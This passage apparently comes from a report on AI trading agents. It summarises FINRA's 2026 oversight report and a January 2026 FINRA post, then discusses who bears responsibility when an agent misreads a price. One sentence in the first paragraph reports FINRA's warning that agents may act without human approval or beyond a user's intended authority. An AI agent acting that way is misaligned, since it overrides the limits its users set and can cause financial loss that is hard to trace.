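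FINRA repeated this position in its annual oversight report of December 2025, the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. In the chapter *GenAI*, FINRA warns that inaccurate market data can affect decisions and that outdated training data can distort a model's output. It also warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace.

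The chapter suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the results regularly. These records would also help a firm find out whether a false figure caused a loss. FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" these measures, so they aren't required. FINRA does require firms to have a supervisory system, but the system has to be reasonably designed for the firm's business and doesn't have to catch every error.

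In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA official Ruppert listed agents that execute trades among the types that firms were beginning to explore. Ruppert added that the post created no new rules and did not relieve firms of any existing duties. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) describes the post as an invitation to firms to share their experience while FINRA works on its guidance.

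These documents set out a firm's duties, but they don't specify how accurate an agent has to be or who pays for a bad trade. Responsibility is fairly clear when a broker's own agent gives a client false information. It is less clear when a Robinhood customer tells an agent to trade without asking for confirmation and the model misreads a price. In that case, the customer gave the instruction, an AI company supplied the model, and the broker carried out a valid order. FINRA's position binds only its member firms. Investment advisers in the United States and firms in the European Union and the United Kingdom answer to other regulators, whose rules may divide responsibility differently.
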